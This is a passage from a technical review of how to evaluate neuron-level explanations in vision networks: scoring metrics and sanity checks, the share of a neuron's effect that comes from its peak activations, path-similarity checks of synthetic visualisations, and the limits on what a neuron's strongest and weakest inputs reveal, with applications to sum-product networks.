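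A low score is therefore weak evidence that a picture is unfaithful. A high score shows that the picture carries information about the neuron, but that information may concern something that only accompanies what causes the neuron to respond, as in the grass example. Comparing scores with and without pictures, as the Tübingen experiments did, removes what people could have guessed anyway, but the difference still depends on both the picture and how well people interpret it.

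Measures of readability have a similar limit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates the "clarity" of a set of example images, or how easy it is to see what they have in common, and checks in user studies that this score agrees with people's impressions. A clear set of examples could still leave out half of what activates the neuron.

A model cannot always replace people in tests of explanations. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) covered parts of images according to three explanation methods, then compared people's accuracy with a classifier's. The people's results ranked the methods clearly, but the classifier's did not. Testing whether an explanation is useful to people requires human participants. Whether it is faithful to the neuron is a separate question, which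 one can answer by calculation from the neuron's activations on enough images.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its peak

The collapse at the 99th percentile would matter little if a neuron influenced the network mainly through its highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this influence in ResNet-50. They set one neuron's activation to zero, ran the network on ImageNet's validation photographs, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error that also takes confidence into account) changed for each photograph. They combined the two changes into a single number per photograph, ignored its sign, and repeated the procedure for every neuron.

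They then sorted the photographs by how strongly each one activated the neuron and added up their effects, starting with the strongest activator. If every photograph had the same effect, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the total.

| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of effect, first layer (%) | Share of effect, last block of layers (%) | Share of effect, all neurons (%) |
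|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2% (100) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2% (1,000) | 2.7 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| 10% (5,000) | 12.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| 50% (25,000) | 55.2 | 84.6 | 77.5 |

On average, each of the top 100 photographs has nearly eight times the effect of a typical one, but together they account for only 1.5 per cent of the total effect because there are so few of them. The top 10 per cent of photographs account for less than a third.

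The exact shares depend on what replaces the activation. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a tenth of all images and 5 on the rest, and its effect is proportional to the change in its activation. Setting it to zero disturbs every image, and the top tenth accounts for only 12 per cent of the total effect. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average, 5.1, would raise that share to 50 per cent. Many real neurons may have a constant part like this, which affects the output without distinguishing one image from another. The table could therefore understate the importance of the peak, though the results would have to change a great deal before 15 photographs were enough.

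Oikarinen and Weng found that weaker activations often have a different cause from strong ones, so a small share may not be harmless. One neuron in the last block responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. The 2023 human study had argued that its harder questions were fair because a neuron's activations form a single smooth hump, with no separate cluster at the top. The snow neuron may be a reason to doubt this argument, because a continuous range of activations can still contain different kinds of image.

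This limits every method that shows only a peak, even if it finds the peak accurately. Activation maximisation usually produces higher activations than any real image does. The most likely input of a sum-product network (SPN) node is also a single point at the top of that node's range. Using a distribution of images does not by itself solve the problem, because Zhou and colleagues tuned theirs to match the four strongest photographs. They could reach lower activations by reducing λ, and Bayes-TrEx, which chooses a target activation, could be run at several levels.

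Oikarinen and Weng instead describe the whole range in words, as a weighted sum of concepts. One of their explanations begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the activation for a new photograph, a separate model that matches images with text estimates the probability that each concept is present, and these probabilities replace the words in the sum. If a photograph has a 0.9 probability of showing skis and 0.1 of showing a snowmobile, those two terms contribute 2.34 + 0.28 = 2.62. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on photographs kept aside for testing. The model used for prediction should differ from the one that helped to write the explanation, because otherwise the same error could affect both the explanation and the predictions without showing up in the score.

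### Scoring a description against every image

The reliability of such a score depends on its formula, and researchers have used many different ones. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues brought 19 evaluation methods into one framework. Each method uses a metric to compare two lists of numbers. One list records how strongly the neuron responds to each test image, and the other records how well the description applies to that image.

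One example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the first three activate the neuron, so its list is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The description "dog" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and "animal" gives six ones. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one.

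| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too general, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other descriptions. A common way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them, but this measures only recall.

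Two sanity checks provide a general test of metrics. The missing labels test starts with a correct description and removes half of its positive labels at random, which makes it too specific. The extra labels test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. For a metric to pass, Oikarinen and colleagues required its score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of neurons. They ran the checks on real neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

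Metrics fail most often when activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 images and the description matches it exactly, so every metric in the following table starts at 1.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

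Accuracy hardly changes because almost none of the images activate the neuron or fit the description. AUC is the probability that an activating image gets a higher prediction than a non-activating one, with ties counted as half, so ten wrong labels among 9,990 non-activating images barely affect it.

Five of the 18 metrics tested passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score combines precision and recall, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. On neurons whose correct description was already known, correlation was the best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Cosine similarity came second, but adding a constant to a neuron's activations can distort it. A metric must pass both checks to be reliable, but passing them does not guarantee that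 it is.

The choice of test images matters as much as the formula. Correlation fails the extra labels test when half of the images come from the top of the neuron's range and the other half are random. If the extra labels fall on one image in a thousand, a random sample of 25 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing any. Bills and colleagues used this mix of top and random samples in 2023, when they had GPT-4 predict the activations of a language model's neurons from written explanations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), their system is still one of two that dominate the scoring of features in language models, and the other is about 150 times cheaper.

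The framework also shows a weakness in the human experiments, in which a picture that is far too general could still score nearly full marks. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 task as roughly a measure of AUC, because people choose between an activating and a non-activating image. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and 5 per cent of the photographs that leave it inactive show other animals. Someone who thinks it responds to all animals would choose correctly between a pet and a random inactive photograph 97.5 per cent of the time.

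### Scoring pictures and distributions

These sanity checks alter labels, but a picture used as an explanation has none. Oikarinen and colleagues note that their framework can handle explanations other than text if each test image can be given a number. For a picture, this number must measure how similar the test image is to it, in whatever respect affects the neuron's response. People can judge this similarity, as they did in the Tübingen experiments, or a similarity model can calculate it. Either way, the score applies to the picture and the judge together, so trying several similarity models would show how much it depends on the judge.

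The similarity model must not rely on the neuron under study. If it compared images by how strongly they activate this neuron, any strongly activating picture, even speckle, would predict the neuron's response perfectly. The test images must also be new, so they should exclude the photographs or patches that VITAL builds its pictures from, which are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. They should be a random sample of the images the network normally processes, large enough to include some that activate the neuron. Choosing only extremes would bring back the problem of overly general explanations.

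Both sanity checks can be adapted to a set of pictures. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs, removing all the cats from the set should lower the set's score, and so should adding pictures made for an unrelated neuron. The removal check does not work for a single picture, because there is nothing to remove. Even a perfectly accurate single picture may deserve a low score, since a picture of a dog does not predict that cats will activate the neuron.

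A distribution of images can make predictions without a similarity model. It may seem natural to use the probability q(x) that it gives each test image, but this would mostly reward common images. In the earlier example of three images with activations of 0, 1 and 3, setting λ to 1 gave them probabilities of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12, so the image with the highest activation came last. What matters is how much more probable an image has become than it was under the prior. Dividing the formula for q(x) by p(x) and taking logarithms gives

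log(q(x)/p(x)) = λa(x) − log Z

For the three images, the left-hand side is −0.52, 0.48 and 2.48. These values differ by exactly as much as the activations do. If q is exact and λ is positive, the left-hand side has a correlation of 1 with the activation, so any drop below 1 measures the error in the distribution.

EnergyDPS produces samples without calculating q(x), so this ratio would have to be estimated. One could train a classifier to distinguish steered samples from unsteered ones made by the same diffusion model. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, the logarithm of its odds approximates log(q(x)/p(x)). Real photographs would be a poor substitute for the unsteered samples, because the classifier could then distinguish the two sets by the diffusion model's style. An SPN trained to imitate a neuron is simpler to test, because it can calculate the probability that the neuron fires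 on any image, and one can compare this directly with the neuron's actual response.

The three human experiments tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, not SPNs. Vergari and colleagues inspected the pictures of their SPN nodes, compared some with the nearest training images, and used the nodes' activations to classify images, but none of these steps used a picture to predict an activation.

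A prediction test on SPN nodes would take little computation, as their inputs were binary pixels and one can count how many pixels of an image match the picture. In the two-variable network, such a test could find an error in the picture for components B and C. Both have the picture (0,0), which correctly predicts that (0,0) activates them most and (1,1) least. But it also predicts that (0,1) and (1,0) activate them equally, because each matches the picture in one place. B gives 0.18 for (0,1) and 0.08 for (1,0), and C gives the reverse. A test that used only the strongest and weakest inputs, as the easiest version of the human task did, would give the picture a perfect score for both nodes.

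## What the strongest input can and cannot establish, from 2023

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes synthetic pictures the same way as photographs, without relying on people to interpret the pictures. They also proved limits on what even an ideal viewer could work out from a neuron's strongest and weakest inputs.

### Comparing paths through the layers

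A faithful picture should take much the same path through the network as natural images do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on output neurons of Inception V1, using the same 2017 search method as the human experiments. Each output neuron's class is known, so it was clear which photographs to compare.

For each layer, they listed the activations that a picture and a photograph produced and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. For example, the lists (9, 7, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 3, 0) have a Spearman correlation of 1. The very high activations that synthetic pictures often produce therefore don't lower the correlation by themselves. Two measures that depend on size, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, led to the same conclusions.

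Two photographs of cats also differ from each other, so the correlation needs something to compare it with. Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of the same class as the upper baseline and photographs of different classes as the lower one. They then rescaled the results:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose photographs of the same class correlate at 0.6, photographs of different classes correlate at 0.2, and a picture correlates at 0.3 with photographs of its class. The score is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other.

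Geirhos and colleagues calculated only a fraction of the correlations, because comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. They drew ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the low-scoring layers, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with a synthetic cat picture as with a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic picture may differ from photographs in low-level features, but the mismatch extended to layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these synthetic pictures do not explain how the network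 processes natural images.

The rise near the output is weak evidence in favour of the pictures. An output neuron is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so any search that raises it must produce large activations in the hidden neurons with large weights, and photographs of the class tend to do the same. The pictures could still produce those activations in an unusual way.

A reviewer suggested that the pictures might score badly just because they are unlike the training images. In response, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but classifiers are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it, and NINCO has no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than the synthetic pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last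 few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore seems insufficient to explain the low scores. However, the new baselines compare unfamiliar photographs with one another, and two unfamiliar images could share an unusual path through the network. Comparing unfamiliar photographs with familiar ones would have been a more direct test.

### What the path check can miss

Geirhos and colleagues propose this measurement as a sanity check for every new visualisation method. Failing it is evidence against a method, but a method can pass and still produce misleading pictures. In their example, a neuron responds to grass, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and the neuron's picture shows a realistic cow in a field. The picture would pass even though the neuron does not respond to the cow. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron also pass, almost by definition.

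A low score also needs careful interpretation, because the correlation covers a whole layer, including neurons that don't affect the one under study. If most photographs of cats include furniture and the picture shows only a cat's face, the missing furniture lowers the correlation whether or not furniture affects the cat neuron. The correlation also depends on position. The largest layer of Inception V1 has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so moving an ear changes which values are high. The baseline for photographs of the same class allows for some of this variation. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the neuron, as VITAL does when it makes pictures, would come closer to measuring a path.

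The measurements cover only one visualisation method, applied to the output neurons of one network, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. They also show that someone with access to a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations.

### Later comparisons of synthetic and natural images

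*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the path check to a search that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. Leaving out the random transformations, the search maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) lists the activations in a chosen earlier layer. The second term keeps these activations close to those of the photograph. Averaged over all layers, conventional visualisations again did poorly. The new pictures, however, correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other.

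This high score is partly a result of the method, since the search rewards pictures whose representations inside the network are similar to a photograph's. Without the second term, the pictures became more like conventional visualisations. When λ was large, the pictures scored very well in early layers but worse in later ones.

A picture can match the photographs of a class better than they match each other without being more faithful than a photograph. Suppose half the variance in each photograph's activations is common to the class and half is particular to that photograph. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, but a picture with only the common half correlates with each of them at 0.71. The picture scores higher because, like an average, it lacks the variation particular to each photograph.

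Another experiment in the paper shows how such a picture can mislead. Accentuating the "school bus" neuron in a photograph of an iguana changes the photograph considerably, even though the iguana inhibited that neuron more than almost any other. A viewer might conclude that the original photograph contained something the network treats as bus-like. The paper therefore recommends pairing the picture with a map of the regions that affected the neuron in the original photograph.

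Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared synthetic and natural images in other ways. Görgün and colleagues mapped how images of five dog breeds activated the layer just before the output. Images from the frequency search all landed at a single point away from the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the right clusters. DeepInversion's also fell in the right clusters, although the dogs in them were hard to recognise. The map covers only one late layer, so it cannot show whether the synthetic images activated earlier layers in the way photographs do.

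*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of human tissue images, measures the distance between the features of generated and real images. The features come from networks chosen to approximate human judgements of image similarity. A generated image could score well on this measure of resemblance while activating the classifier by an unusual path.

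The most direct support for separate paths comes from *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026). A few optimised edits to a blank image can bring its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image, close to that of a target. When the edited image was gradually blended into a natural image of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. The paper interprets this as evidence of two separate paths to the same representation.

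Because the inputs are blended in pixels, the blend does not identify the hidden neurons involved, but a dip in activation still suggests that the two inputs act through different ones. In the earlier two-pixel example, the neuron's two strongest inputs activate different first-layer neurons, and an equal blend of them does not activate the neuron at all. Both inputs could still be common, so acting through different hidden neurons does not by itself make either input unnatural.

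### Predicting a neuron from its two extremes

A better search might produce pictures that pass the path check, so the theory in *Don't trust your eyes* assumes a perfect search. The viewer receives the exact inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, and may use any rule to predict the activation f(x) for every other input. Pixel values and activations all lie between 0 and 1. The rule's error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation on any input.

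Predicting that a neuron's activation will be the midpoint between its lowest and highest values requires no pictures and is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

The idea of the proof is to find two neurons that share their extremes but differ in between. For example, with a single input x:

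f₁(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both neurons have their weakest input at 0 and their strongest at 1, with the same activations there. The viewer receives the same information about both, so any rule must make the same predictions for both. At x = 0.5 the actual activations are 0.1 and 0.9, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the neurons. The viewer cannot tell whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

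Geirhos and colleagues use a more extreme pair of functions. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two inputs, and the other has reached its maximum by then, which raises the unavoidable error to half the range. For any neuron whose activation varies, they construct such a pair with the same extremes as the neuron. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either, because the first function is the best fit to some training data and the second is the best fit to other data.

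Showing more pictures, as in a gallery of photographs, does not remove the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten strongest inputs and still behave differently close to them. The theorem is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people beat chance, because it rules out a guarantee of success but still allows success with particular neurons.

The theorem concerns the worst input, however rare it is. In the example, if all values of x are equally common, the two functions differ by 0.4 on average, so any rule has an average error of at least 0.2 for one of them. If nearly all real inputs lay close to 0 or 1, the average error could be tiny. Geirhos and colleagues argue, fairly, that functions this simple are hard to dismiss as contrived, but they do not establish how often training produces neurons like their counterexamples or how often a picture misleads in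 practice.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A viewer who knows something else about the neuron can rule out some possible functions. The table shows for which kinds of function the two extremes are then enough. "No" means that no rule works for every function of that kind.

| What the viewer knows about the neuron | Can predict the activation, exactly or closely | Can tell which extreme it is closer to |
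|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
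| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions f₁ and f₂ are computed by small ReLU networks, are piecewise linear and never decrease, so they illustrate all of the first three rows. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove a smaller unavoidable error, a quarter of the range.

A limit on how steeply a neuron's activation can change narrows its possible values between the extremes, if the limit is low enough. Suppose the activation has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and can change at most 1.2 times as fast as the input. At x = 0.5 it must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A limit of 2 would allow any value from 0 to 1 there.

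The result for weighted sums of several inputs is surprising, since the strongest input of a first-layer neuron is a scaled copy of its weights. The difference comes from the limits on the search. Consider two neurons whose pixels must lie between 0 and 1:

g₁(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

g₂(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both neurons have their lowest activation, 0, at (0,1) and their highest, 1, at (1,0). Yet at (1,1) the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the search instead limits the input's length to 1, the strongest input is (0.99, −0.11) for the first neuron and (0.11, −0.99) for the second, which distinguishes them.

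With a length limit ρ on the input, the strongest input and the highest and lowest activations fully determine a weighted sum w·x + b. The highest activation is ρ‖w‖ + b and the lowest is −ρ‖w‖ + b. Their average is b, half their difference divided by ρ is the length of w, and the strongest input gives the direction of w. Erhan and colleagues fixed the input length in 2009, so their picture of a first-layer neuron, together with its two extreme activations, is a complete explanation of its weighted sum. Geirhos and colleagues remark that removing the bounds on pixels or adding regularisation could make such functions predictable.

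Geirhos and colleagues suggest designing networks with more structure of this kind, and they looked for early evidence that this would help. For 84 neurons in Inception V1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. People had predicted a neuron's responses better when this angle was smaller at the start of the search, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their scores. But the relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, of how straight the search path was, showed no relationship. They call the evidence very preliminary.

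### Using pictures to form hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise combining them with examples from the dataset. In their conference slides, they call generating hypotheses the best use of the method. The theorem does not rule out this use, because a researcher who tests a hypothesis measures activations at other inputs. For example, a single measurement at x = 0.5 distinguishes f₁ from f₂.

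*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), an example of exploratory use, visualises features inside diffusion models, which produce an image over many time steps. To choose a step, it records how often each feature is among the most active ones. For one feature, the strongest visualisation came from a lower peak in this frequency, so the step at which a feature is most often active is not necessarily the step at which it can be activated most strongly.

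### The same tests for a sum-product network

The input that is most likely under a sum-product network (SPN) node's own distribution might still fail a path check. In the earlier example of a 100-pixel node whose leaves each give their preferred value a probability of 0.9, the most likely image puts every leaf at its highest activation. A typical image from the node's distribution differs from it in about ten pixels.

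Geirhos and colleagues do not include SPNs among their classes of function, but the definitions are enough to apply the theoretical test to SPNs. Components B and C of the earlier two-variable network form a counterexample. Both give their highest probability, 0.72, to (0,0) and their lowest, 0.02, to (1,1). They differ only in which of the other two inputs gets 0.18 and which gets 0.08. A viewer who knows only the extremes cannot tell the two components apart, so any prediction for (0,1) is wrong by at least 0.05 for one of them.

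Knowing the structure narrows the possibilities. A viewer who knows that the node multiplies two leaves can infer that the leaves' probabilities for 0 multiply to 0.72 and their probabilities for 1 to 0.02. The only solutions are 0.9 and 0.8 in either order, which are B and C. Predicting 0.13 for both middle inputs is then never wrong by more than 0.05, whereas the midpoint rule predicts 0.37 and could be wrong by 0.35. With 100 leaves, however, the viewer would have only two numbers from which to work out 100 unknown probabilities.

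The main advantage of an SPN is that one can calculate much more than its most likely input. The marginal probability that X = 0 is 0.9 under B and 0.8 under C, which distinguishes the two nodes. The marginal probabilities of all the variables determine every output of a product of leaves, but they may not determine every output of a sum node. For example, if X and Y are each 0 half the time, (0,0) has a probability of 0.25 when they are independent and 0.5 when they are always equal.

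A researcher can also use an ordinary network's weights to calculate a neuron's exact activation for any chosen input. Unlike that network, the SPN also gives exact totals over sets of inputs too large to list, such as all images in which a certain pixel is on. These totals are exact for the model, but only a comparison with real images can show whether the model is accurate.

| What is available | What it determines | What it leaves open |
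|---|---|---|
| Strongest and weakest inputs of an unknown neuron, with activations | Two outputs and the range | The outputs in between |
| The same for a weighted sum plus a constant, with a length limit | Every output | Which inputs are common |
| Most likely input of an SPN node, with its probability | One output and an upper limit on the rest | The other outputs |
| The complete SPN | The probability of any complete or partial input | Whether real inputs follow the model |
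| The exact distribution q of Zhou and colleagues, with the prior and a positive λ | The difference in activation between any two possible inputs | The overall level of activation |

The third row assumes that someone has found the most likely input, and finding it is NP-hard for SPNs in general. The last row follows from the earlier formula for log(q(x)/p(x)) and requires the probabilities themselves, not just sampled images.
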